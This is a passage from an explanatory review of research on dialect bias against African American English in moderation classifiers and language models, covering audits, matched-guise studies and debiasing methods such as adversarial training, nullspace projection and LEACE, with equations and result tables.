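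*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites results from HateCheck, a set of short test sentences written for hate speech detectors. Four models handled harmless profanity almost perfectly but correctly classified only 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, probably because their training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. They found that the services also over-flagged reclaimed slurs, as well as counter-speech (replies that argue against hate), and missed hateful messages in coded language.

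### Perspective and the sentiment tools

Simple comparisons of average scores show large gaps between dialects. Ghimire ran the open toxicity model toxic-bert on samples of 10,000 texts and got an average toxicity of 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for SAE. The average "identity hate" score was nearly nine times as high for AAE as for SAE, although both were below 0.05.

Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six tools. Perspective and two versions of Detoxify score toxicity, while Flair, VADER and TextBlob score sentiment. VADER and TextBlob use hand-made word lists and rules, and the other four learned from examples.

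Unusual spelling was enough to confuse the toxicity tools. Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a score of 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.24. Detoxify went from 0.03 to 0.76, and even the version of Detoxify built to be less biased went from 0.02 to 0.53. VADER gave both sentences zero. (A word list can't misread a spelling it doesn't contain, but it can't understand the spelling either.)

Resende and colleagues then compared texts with and without expressions from a dictionary of African American speech. On Twitter, the top fifth of Perspective toxicity scores started at 0.25 for tweets without such expressions and at about 0.55 for tweets with at least one. Excluding texts with swearwords made no significant difference. The gaps were smaller in YouTube reviews of acclaimed films, which covered similar subjects, and in transcribed interviews. Topic may therefore explain part of the gap on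 Twitter, but automatic captions probably also standardise spelling, which hides some of the dialect.

The dictionary is a poor test for AAE, though, because it finds about one expression per sentence both in interviews with African Americans and in interviews with White people from Ohio. A tweet with no matches may also be shorter than one with several, so the Twitter comparison is only weak evidence about dialect.

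All these audits lack correct labels for the texts. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, collected such labels for a related task, detecting emotion. They scored tweets from Los Angeles for the density of AAE features and had people label 875 of them. For tweets with many AAE features, they used only the labels of three African American annotators who speak AAE. Among the tweets that weren't angry by these labels, the popular classifier SpanEmo detected anger in 60% of those with many AAE features and 25% of the others.

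The two sets of tweets had different annotators, so the gap could in principle come from the labels. But the AAE speakers generally saw more anger than the other annotators, which should have made false positives on AAE less common. The bigger weakness is that three people can't represent all AAE speakers. Dorn and colleagues also found that features such as "his ass" were more closely related to the anger ratings of the models and outsiders than to those of the AAE speakers, which suggests that the models and outsiders misread the same phrases.

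### The same message in two dialects

Sociolinguists have long used a method called the matched guise, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted it for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They gave a model the words "A person who says", followed by a tweet and "tends to be", and measured the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent" coming next. They compared the probabilities for 2,019 AAE tweets with those for their SAE translations.

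They also ran the test on unpaired tweets and got similar results. Translation isolates the effect of dialect, but AAE speakers also tend to write about particular topics, which may bias a model against them too. An audit that removes all differences in topic could therefore underestimate the harm.

Across 12 models, up to GPT-4, text in African American English evoked much worse stereotypes than naming African Americans did. When GPT-4 was asked about African Americans directly, the adjectives it ranked highest were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, the top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

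Dialect also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical criminal cases. When the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases if the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% if it was in SAE. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for SAE. Because no court decides cases this way, these rates are best read as measures of prejudice.

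Training on human feedback seems to improve a model's associations with a group more than its associations with the group's dialect. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They scored the adjectives each model associated with African Americans and with speakers of African American English on a scale from −2 (least favourable) to 2 (most favourable). The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 for African Americans, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 for speakers of the dialect, a change that wasn't significant. This is only one pair of models, and they may also differ in other ways.

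The matched design also led to a different conclusion about grammar from that of Harris and colleagues. Each of the eight AAE features that Hofmann and colleagues tested, including habitual "be" and the missing "is" in "she a nurse", evoked negative stereotypes on its own, and texts with more features evoked stronger ones. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) likewise found that grammar had the strongest effect on six open models, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody". However, that study measured how strongly a model prefers to continue an AAE text in SAE, rather than stereotypes.

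A careless translation can reintroduce differences in content. In one of Resende and colleagues' pairs, the SAE version says "friends" where the AAE version has the n-word, and Perspective scores them 0.24 and 0.79 respectively. There's no way to know how much of the difference in scores is due to the dialect and how much to the slur. To reduce such errors, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* uses only examples that annotators found natural and on which the models' predictions were stable.

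### Nineteen models, tested with names and with dialect

The broadest matched audit is Petter Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. It covers 19 language models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about short texts without being told the speaker's race or dialect.

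For the dialect experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 pairs of self-introductions and 20 pairs of short messages. To turn the SAE versions into AAE, Törnberg applied nine features, such as habitual "be", double negatives and "-in'" for "-ing". The models answered the questions about toxicity and anger for the messages, and the other questions for the introductions. The gaps below are differences in the share of "yes" answers, averaged over the models.

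| Question | Gap, AAE minus SAE | Models with a gap in this direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 points | 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −68.8 points | 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −30.5 points | 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −17.9 points | 16 |
| Is the message angry? | +15.3 points | 19 |
| Is the message toxic? | +9.1 points | 18 |

Llama 4 Maverick was the most extreme overall. It labeled the tone professional for 93.7% of the SAE introductions and none of the AAE ones. For 22% of the AAE introductions and none of the SAE ones, it labeled the speaker as likely to have been in prison.

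The gap in toxicity is especially relevant to moderation. None of the nine features adds a swearword, so swearing can't explain the gap. The gap in professional tone is much larger but harder to interpret, because many people take "professional" to mean formal, standard English. The experiment didn't include casual SAE texts, which would have shown how much of the penalty is for informality.

In the names experiment, Törnberg inserted names into 211 short self-introductions, such as "Hi, I'm [name]. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Each pair consisted of a name typical of White Americans and an Arab, Asian, Black or Hispanic name of the same gender. The experiment used 39 questions and produced about four million answers.

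The gaps were far smaller than those for dialect, and only 116 of 2,964 tests were significant. Black names lowered the share of "yes" answers on self-discipline by 6.0 points and raised it on aggression by 1.2 points. But all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable, by an average of 3.1 points, and did the same for people with Arab names, by 7.6 points. Asian names raised the hireability rating by 3.0 points, while Hispanic names made no difference on average.

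Job applicants therefore fared slightly better with a Black name but much worse with AAE. Törnberg suggests that developers trained their models not to discriminate by name, which is easy to test for, and overcorrected, but left the penalty for dialect in place. This fits the comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but Törnberg didn't test any model before and after such training. An auditor who checked only names and hiring might conclude that these models favour minorities.

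The size of the dialect gaps is less certain than their direction. The more than 144,000 answers all concern the same 35 pairs, and repeating questions about those pairs doesn't make the set more representative. All 20 messages express confrontation or frustration, so the results don't show whether a model would call a friendly AAE message toxic. Applying the features systematically may also have produced denser AAE than most people write, and Hofmann and colleagues found that denser AAE evokes stronger stereotypes.

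Törnberg's prompts each contained ten texts drawn from both dialects, which may also have enlarged the gaps. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* had three models rate tweets and their translations on 12 traits. The models rated the AAE versions worse when each tweet was in its own prompt, and the differences mostly grew when both versions were in the same prompt. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. The gaps in Törnberg's results might therefore be smaller in a tool that processes one text at a time.

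The same study tested prompts that named each tweet's dialect. In side-by-side ratings, this made the differences even larger for two of the three models. Hofmann and colleagues found that models describe African Americans positively when the group is named, but they asked about the group in general, without showing the models any AAE. Both findings could hold if a model describes a group positively in general but gives lower ratings to text in its dialect, even when the dialect is labeled.

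All of Törnberg's models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the newest ones.

### Stereotypes or unfamiliar text

A model could penalise AAE because it associates the dialect with stereotypes about its speakers, or partly because unfamiliar text disturbs its predictions. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, provide some evidence on this. They gave ten open-weight models 260 messages in each of four varieties: SAE, AAE, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English. They then measured how likely the models were to use adjectives such as "reliable" or "shady" to describe the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate.

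Negative adjectives were on average about 17% more likely after AAE than after SAE. But Abdullah and Orji also ran a check that most of these audits lack, replacing the messages with trivial facts such as whether the person likes red or blue. Dialect had only modestly larger effects than these facts. AAE also made both words in some pairs of opposites more likely, whereas a pure stereotype would make one more likely and the other less likely. For example, both "dirty" and "clean" became more likely as descriptions of a roommate, though the increase was larger for "dirty".

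They also report a correlation of 0.92 between how hard a variety was for the models to predict and how negative the adjectives were. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are only four data points, one per variety. Nigerian Standard English drew fewer negative adjectives than SAE, and they attribute this to the prestige of Nigerian Standard English. But a language model wrote the Nigerian Standard English texts, which were easier to predict than the SAE tweets, so the difference may just reflect more polished text.

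Hofmann and colleagues found evidence against unfamiliarity with AAE as the main explanation. Larger models predicted AAE better than smaller ones but showed stronger stereotypes about its speakers. Hofmann and colleagues also tested for a general bias against dialects or against any departure from SAE, and report that neither explains the results. Stereotypes probably account for much of the effect, but a small difference in adjective probabilities isn't good evidence of a stereotype unless the auditor has measured how much trivial changes to the text affect those probabilities.

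A perfect matched pair shows that the dialect changed the score, since nothing else in the text changed, but it can't show where the model's bias came from. The model might have learned it from annotators who misread AAE, from training data with too few harmless AAE texts, or from web pages that mock the dialect, which Hofmann and colleagues suggest as one source. Better labels would help with the first cause but not the last. To find out which one matters, someone has to change the training data and retrain the model, as Dixon and colleagues did when they added harmless Wikipedia passages. Outside auditors can't do that with a model like GPT-5.

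## Trials of removing the speaker's attributes from the model

Unlike an outside auditor, a developer who can retrain a model can try to keep information about the speaker's dialect from reaching the part of the model that makes the decision. Removal is the main alternative to conditioning, and its practical advantage is that the finished classifier doesn't need the speaker's group as an input. Its obvious drawback is that the classifier loses the dialect cues that help to tell a pronoun from an insult.

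### Training the encoder against an attribute predictor

Adversarial training needs three parts: the encoder, a task head that predicts the label from the encoder's vector, and an adversary that predicts the speaker's attribute from the same vector. In the version that Elazar and Goldberg tested, each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder turns some tweets into vectors.
2. The task head predicts each tweet's sentiment, and the adversary predicts its dialect.
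3. Training adjusts the weights of the task head and the adversary to reduce their own losses.
4. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the task loss, but it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before passing it back. The encoder therefore changes in the direction that makes dialect harder to predict.

The encoder ends up minimising L_task − λ × L_adversary, where λ sets how much hiding the attribute matters relative to the task.

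If adversarial training works, the adversary should do no better than guessing. On the balanced sentiment task it seemed to work, as the adversary's accuracy stayed around 50% and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, with the same design as the adversary, to predict dialect from the vectors. The new network was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

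| Task and attribute | Attribute recovered, ordinary training | Attribute recovered, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

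An adversary at chance shows only that this particular adversary has failed. The encoder keeps changing to defeat it, whereas the new network trains on fixed vectors. Elazar and Goldberg found that new networks could also recover the attributes from the tweets the encoder was trained on, with accuracies of 58% to 64%, so the problem was not limited to unseen tweets. Rare words seem to be part of the explanation. Tweets whose dialect the new networks consistently identified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the networks disagreed, and training gives the encoder few chances to adjust how it handles a rare word. Some of the tweets they consistently identified as SAE, such as "I want to be tan again", reveal the group through their subject rather than their dialect.

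Making the adversary larger or increasing λ didn't help on the sentiment task. Five adversaries at once reduced recovery to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the task. On data with a 4:1 skew, five adversaries reduced recovery from 73.5% to 58.6%, while sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%. (Liu and colleagues' Debiased-TC also relies on an adversary, so the same doubt applies to how completely it hides the group, though not to the error gaps they measured.)

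### Projecting the attribute out of the vector

Iterative nullspace projection, the method of Ravfogel and colleagues, leaves the encoder alone and edits its output. Suppose a linear classifier predicts dialect from the vector h using a vector of weights w. Its prediction depends on h only through the product wᵀh, so one can make the classifier useless by subtracting the part of h that lies along w:

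h′ = h − (wᵀh / wᵀw) w

Now wᵀh′ is zero for every text. Other directions may still reveal dialect, so the developer repeats this step with a new classifier each time, then refits the final layer. On the *Bias in Bios* biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds on BERT's vectors, which have 768 dimensions.

They tested the method on the emoji-based sentiment task at four levels of skew. Each level had equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, and equal numbers of AAE and SAE tweets. The gap in the table is the difference in true positive rates between the two dialects.

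| AAE share of happy tweets | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 19 points | 16 points |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 29 points | 22 points |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 38 points | 24 points |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 45 points | 15 points |

The "before" columns are some of the clearest evidence that a link between group and label causes error gaps, because the gap more than doubles when only that link changes. But the gap is 19 points even without any skew, and projection barely reduces it, so the link can't be the only cause.

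At the highest skew, projection cut the gap by two-thirds but lowered accuracy by 17 points. Some of that drop probably came from losing the shortcut, since accuracy had risen with the skew. But a classifier trained on balanced data reached 76% without the shortcut, so projection must also have removed some information about sentiment.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaced the many rounds with a single formula. The paper proves that no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess, under any convex loss (cross-entropy is one), if and only if the groups have the same average vector. One direction is easy to see, because a linear classifier's average score for a group is the score it would give the group's average vector. If those vectors are the same, the classifier can't score one group higher than the other on average.

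LEACE makes the smallest edit that equalises the averages. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' average vectors, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. For two groups, their formula reduces to:

h′ = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction measures how far a text lies along the difference between the groups, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ. The fraction differs by exactly 1 between the two groups' averages, so the subtraction cancels the difference between them. LEACE does less damage to the rest of the vector than nullspace projection because it removes one direction, while nullspace projection may remove hundreds.

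### What linear removal leaves behind

Two groups can have the same average and still be distinguishable. Suppose one feature is always 0 for SAE tweets, and +1 or −1 equally often for AAE tweets. Both averages are 0, so a logistic regression fitted to this feature would give every tweet the same probability of being AAE, but squaring the feature would reveal the dialect every time.

Real word vectors can retain gender information that a linear classifier can't detect. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied their projection to word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. They warn that the method protects an attribute only from linear classifiers, so it is poorly suited to a model with several layers after the edit.

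Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested several removal methods by trying to recover the removed attribute with nonlinear classifiers. On BERT vectors fine-tuned for the task, even after the best of the earlier methods, the classifiers predicted race 12 to 13 points above chance in two tasks with AAE tweets, and gender 14 points above chance in the biographies. Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of small encoders to reduce a measure of both linear and nonlinear dependence between vector and attribute. It brought recovery close to chance, but the loss in sentiment accuracy grew as they skewed the data towards 80/20.

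The loss of accuracy also depends on the model. When Obliviator removed gender from the biographies using vectors from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy fell only mildly, provided the method could use the occupation labels during removal. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that, with another method, strong removal often meant deleting a large part of the vector space. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, it is infeasible to block every nonlinear classifier and keep the rest of the vector intact. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for a nonlinear method, under stated conditions on the population.

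### Whether hiding the attribute narrows error gaps

If a developer hides the attribute completely, the classifier meets demographic parity on data similar to the data used to remove it. It may still fail equalized odds, like the hypothetical moderation classifier that flagged 34% of tweets in each dialect.

When group and label go together, removal can even create an error gap. Take the MOJI proportions and imagine an ideal sentiment score that is 1 for every happy tweet and 0 for every sad one, whatever the dialect. Since 80% of AAE tweets and 20% of SAE tweets are happy, the average scores are 0.8 and 0.2. LEACE doesn't allow any linear score to have different averages for the two dialects. The simplest way to meet that condition is to lower every AAE score by 0.3 and raise every SAE score by 0.3:

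| | Happy | Sad | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAE | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| SAE | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A threshold of 0.5 still separates happy from sad, but happy AAE tweets now score only 0.2 above it, while happy SAE tweets score 0.8 above. With some noise in the scores, the classifier will miss more happy AAE tweets than happy SAE ones, a gap that the original score did not have.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove in general that if group and label are associated, no linear score computed from LEACE-edited vectors can both distinguish the labels on average and have the same average for both groups within each label. Perfect nonlinear erasure faces the same conflict, which is the familiar one between demographic parity and equalized odds.

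Their alternative removes only the differences between groups found among texts with the same label. In the example, this would leave the ideal score unchanged. He and colleagues tested it on face photographs and chest X-rays, but not on text. On those images, it recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost with LEACE. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar idea in their sentiment and biography experiments, fitting each attribute classifier to texts with a single task label. That may be why their method narrowed the gap so much on the most skewed data.

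A classifier's error gap can change even when the attribute remains equally hard to detect in its input. In the biographies, Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors, which reduced the gender gap in true positive rates across occupations from 19.8 points to 8.4 and lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the occupation classifier to the same edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 15.8 points.

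*Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) found no correlation across many methods between how well a new classifier could recover the attribute and the size of the gaps in true positive rates. The experiments used tweet sentiment and the biographies. The methods included nullspace projection, adversarial training, reweighting or resampling the data, and the gated model, which adds the speaker's group instead of hiding it.

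Removal did narrow gaps in the experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues, and Akbari and colleagues found that gaps on the AAE sentiment data shrank as they removed race more completely. But a developer can't infer the size of the gap from how well the attribute is hidden, and has to measure it separately.

### False positives when the labels are biased

Removing the speaker's attributes also doesn't correct biased labels. If annotators labelled friendly uses of "ass" as offensive, a classifier with no information about dialect can still learn to treat the word as offensive.

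Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried adversarial training on the Davidson and Founta corpora. They first trained a recurrent network in the ordinary way, then alternated between training an adversary to detect AAE and training the network's encoder to push the adversary's output towards 50%. They tested each model on the AAE tweets in its own test set and on 20,000 tweets from the Blodgett corpus, which they assumed were all inoffensive. The table shows how often the models wrongly labelled AAE tweets as offensive or abusive.

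| Training data | Test tweets | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founta | Founta, AAE | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Blodgett | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson | Davidson, AAE | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | Blodgett | 23.7% | 24.3% |

Accuracy fell by about one point on each corpus. Xia and colleagues attribute the failure on the Davidson corpus to a shortage of harmless examples, because annotators had labelled 97% of its AAE test tweets toxic. The false positive rate was therefore measured on only 49 tweets, and the increase of 4.3 points amounts to about two of them. The shortage in the test set can't explain the slight increase on the 20,000 Blodgett tweets, but a shortage of harmless AAE tweets in the training data could explain both increases.

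The improvement on the Founta corpus is small, and Xia and colleagues report false positives only for AAE. A model that flagged less text in every dialect could produce the same figures without narrowing the gap between dialects. They also couldn't remove all the information about dialect from the model. The adversary's accuracy fell by at most 10 points, and trying to remove more made the hate speech classifier much worse.

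Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, left adversarial training out of their comparison because these results had disappointed them. They used RoBERTa and the Founta corpus to test other ways of weakening the link between dialect and label. In one, they trained the main model alongside a simple classifier that received only the tweet's dialect probabilities, so that learning what dialect alone could predict would do less to reduce the training error. They discarded the simple classifier after training. In another, they trained the model on only a third of the tweets, either those hardest for it to classify or a random selection.

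They also tried correcting the labels. They had the language model GPT-3 translate AAE tweets into White-aligned English, and if a classifier judged the translation of a tweet labeled toxic to be non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE labels. In the table, the last two columns come from tweets by people who had stated their race.

| Method | False positives, AAE tweets | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, White authors |
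| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Dialect-only classifier | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Correcting the labels worked best on both measures, reducing the gap between authors from 5.4 points to 3.7. The dialect-only classifier reduced it to 5.1, no better than training on a random third of the data. Training on the hardest third reduced false positives on AAE tweets but left the gap at 5.3 points, because the model flagged fewer tweets from both groups.

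The comparison shows that the labels matter, but not that the new labels are right. The procedure could only change an AAE tweet from toxic to non-toxic, so it was bound to reduce flags for AAE. The translations also removed more than dialect. In one, "Retweet if you fuck with this" became "Retweet if you like this", and in another the n-word became "guy". Zhou and colleagues agreed with 84% of the label changes in a sample of 50, but they warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE. They recommend that AAE speakers or experts do the labelling.

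### Removal without attribute labels

All the removal methods so far require the speaker's attribute for the texts used to fit them, and many platforms don't have it. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried using people's self-descriptions instead. The task was to predict whether readers of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had found an answer helpful, and the self-descriptions came from the writers' profiles.

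Let h be the vector for the question and answer, and s the vector for the author's self-description. The method, H-SAL, averages the products of the two over n examples:

C = (1/n) Σ hᵢsᵢᵀ

It then uses a standard matrix decomposition to find the k directions in h that vary most strongly with the self-descriptions, and removes them. The edited vector is h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h, where the columns of U are those directions. The finished classifier doesn't need the profile.

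The table compares H-SAL with a version that uses the attribute labels themselves. The figures are averages over BERT and two larger language models. The gap is twice the standard deviation of the groups' true positive rates, which for two groups is the difference between their rates.

| Site and attribute | Gap: no removal | Gap: labels | Gap: profiles | Accuracy: no removal | Accuracy: labels | Accuracy: profiles |
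| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StackOverflow, country | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 67.4% | 66.8% | 65.1% |
| Mathematics, country | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 61.0% | 60.9% | 57.1% |
| English, country | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 59.3% | 59.5% | 57.8% |
| SuperUser, gender | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 58.8% | 59.1% | 58.1% |

Profiles can evidently stand in for labels in some settings, and for country on StackOverflow they did better. A profile may mention a city, an employer and a native language, which together say more than a country code. On the English site neither version helped much, and the gains for gender were small. (The gender labels were themselves guesses from display names.)

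The comparison of gaps gives H-SAL an advantage, because it removed 50 directions and the version with labels removed only a few. The number of directions doesn't fully explain the difference, though, since removing 50 random directions left the StackOverflow gap at 10.8 points. H-SAL's loss of accuracy is easy to underestimate. Half the answers were helpful, so guessing would score 50%, and on the Mathematics site H-SAL lost 3.9 of the 11 points by which the classifier beat guessing. A classifier closer to guessing also tends to have smaller gaps anyway.

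Shao and colleagues still needed attribute labels to measure the gaps. A platform without these labels could apply the method but couldn't check whether the gaps had narrowed.

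## Trials of adding the speaker's attributes to raise accuracy

Removing the speaker's attributes often lowered a model's accuracy. Other researchers have instead added the speaker's age or gender to try to reduce errors. The idea is plausible because groups use some words differently. *Neural User Factor Adaptation for Text Classification* (Huang and Paul, 2019) cites an earlier finding that women were more likely than men to use "weakness" positively (presumably as in "a weakness for chocolate"). A sentiment classifier given the speaker's gender could account for that difference.

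Most of these trials report only an average over all speakers, so they can't show whether any group's error gap changed.

### Separate classifiers for each group

Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, tested three tasks on Trustpilot customer reviews written in Danish, French, German, British English and American English. The first was to predict sentiment, labelled as one, three or five stars, and the second was to predict the topic, meaning the kind of company. The third was to predict the reviewer's age group with models built for each gender, or gender with models built for each age group.

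The method needs the reviewer's group both in training and afterwards:

1. Train word embeddings separately on men's and women's reviews. An embedding is a list of numbers for a word, learned from the words that occur near it, so "weakness" can get a different list in each set.
2. Turn each review into 500 features, which summarise the embeddings of its words.
3. Train one logistic regression on each gender's reviews, and classify every new review with the one for the reviewer's gender.

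Hovy did the same for reviewers under 35 and over 45. The comparison model used embeddings and training data that mixed the two groups. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the five countries.

| Groups | Task | Mixed | Separate | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | Sentiment | 61.92 | 62.16 | 0.24 |
| Gender | Topic | 55.95 | 56.43 | 0.48 |
| Gender | Reviewer's age | 59.15 | 59.53 | 0.38 |
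| Age | Sentiment | 55.89 | 56.44 | 0.55 |
| Age | Topic | 53.22 | 53.26 | 0.04 |
| Age | Reviewer's gender | 57.05 | 57.59 | 0.54 |

The separate classifiers did better in 23 of the 30 comparisons, but only eight of those gains were statistically significant. Hovy also found one significant loss, of 1.5 points, in classifying German reviews by topic with reviewers split by age.

Women and older reviewers gave more positive ratings, but Hovy balanced the sentiment labels, so the classifiers couldn't use that difference. The small gains therefore probably reflect real differences in how the groups write. They may still be of little practical use. To keep the comparison fair, Hovy trained the mixed embeddings on only half of each group's text. A developer who ignored the groups could use all of it, and the extra data might raise the score by more than half a point.

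### Copying each feature once per factor

Separate classifiers can't learn from each other's data. Lynn, Son and colleagues (2017), in *Human Centered NLP with User-Factor Adaptation*, instead trained one classifier on everybody's tweets and gave it extra copies of its features. A factor is a number that describes the speaker, such as age or a score for gender. If x is the list of features and f₁, f₂ and so on are the speaker's factors, the classifier receives:

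Φ(x, u) = ⟨x, f₁x, f₂x, …⟩

With one factor, a word with weight w₀ in the original list and w₁ in the copy contributes w₀ + f₁w₁ to the score, so the same word can count differently for different speakers. A simple logistic regression lacks these combined terms for word and group, which it would need to handle the ambiguous word in the earlier example. In the sarcasm data, "love it" tended to be sarcastic from younger users and sincere from older ones.

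Lynn and colleagues estimated users' ages and genders from up to 200 past tweets per user, because they didn't know the real ones. They tested sentiment, sarcasm and stance (whether a tweet supports or opposes something, such as legal abortion), along with two grammatical tasks. As a control, they replaced the factors with random numbers, which add as many features but no information about the speaker. The table shows F1 scores.

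| Factors | Sentiment | Sarcasm | Stance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.6 | 73.9 | 64.9 |
| Random numbers | 61.1 | 74.0 | 65.3 |
| Age | 61.4 | 74.8 | 64.9 |
| Gender | 61.0 | 75.1 | 65.1 |
| Personality | 61.2 | 75.6 | 66.3 |
| Summary of past tweets | 60.7 | 77.3 | 67.9 |

Adding age and gender significantly improved only sarcasm detection, by about a point. Adding gender did no better than adding random numbers on sentiment. The largest gains came from adding five numbers that summarised each user's earlier writing. These numbers describe an individual rather than a social group.

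### Understanding the text or guessing from the speaker

A classifier can become more accurate on sarcasm without understanding the tweets better, because some people are sarcastic more often than others and it can start from higher odds for them. Lynn and colleagues also tried adding personality scores as ordinary features, which can shift a speaker's odds but can't change what any word contributes. On sarcasm, this worked as well as copying the features (both scored 75.6). On stance, it reached only 65.5, while the best version of copying with personality reached 67.7, so the interaction between speaker and words seems to matter for stance.

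Lynn, Giorgi and colleagues (2019), in *Tweet Classification without the Tweet*, classified tweets from information about the user alone. They used the user's name, profile, location, picture and followed accounts, plus traits estimated from other tweets. This gave an F1 of 74.4 on sarcasm, compared with 74.1 for a model that used only the tweet. On stance, when they scored only the labels "for" and "against", a model using the list of followed accounts reached 72.3. The best system from a 2016 competition, which used the tweets, scored 68.4 on the same users.

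The scores for sentiment were very different, at 42.5 without the tweet and 69.2 with it. They attribute this to stance being a fairly stable trait, while sentiment changes from one message to the next. Age and gender alone were almost useless even for stance, with an F1 of 54.9 across all three labels (including "neutral"), compared with 54.2 for always choosing the most common label.

A moderation classifier could raise its average accuracy in the same way, by learning which users tend to post offensive messages, but this is again the problem of different label rates.

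### Attributes used only in training

Huang and Paul wanted a classifier that benefits from the speaker's attributes in training but doesn't need them afterwards. Their model has one recurrent network for the main task (such as judging whether a review is positive), another for each attribute and one that all the tasks share. Training minimises the loss on the main task plus a weighted loss for predicting the attributes, but reverses the gradient from the attribute predictions, as in adversarial removal. This pushes the shared network towards features that work for every group. Huang and Paul call this adaptation, but it has more in common with attribute removal than with conditioning.

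They compared it with three ordinary models on tweets about flu vaccination and on reviews of music, hotels and restaurants. The table gives F1 scores.

| Texts | Best ordinary model | With gender | With age | With country | With US region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets | 87.9 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 89.3 |
| Music reviews | 79.3 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.8 |
| Hotel reviews | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
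| Restaurant reviews | 87.5 | 88.1 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 88.0 |

The gain of about five points on music reviews may not come from learning how particular groups write, because it is similar for all four attributes. If the model were learning this, one would expect gender and US region to help by different amounts. The age labels were also poor. Huang and Paul got them by running face-analysis software on profile pictures, and when sorting people into two age groups, the software agreed with human annotators only 68% of the time.

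The larger network or the additional training task may have caused the improvement. On music reviews with gender as the attribute, the score stayed within 0.2 points when Huang and Paul separately removed the shared network and the gradient reversal. A control with random attributes, like the one in the 2017 experiments on tweets, would have shown whether the attributes mattered.

### Pretrained models adapted to gender and age

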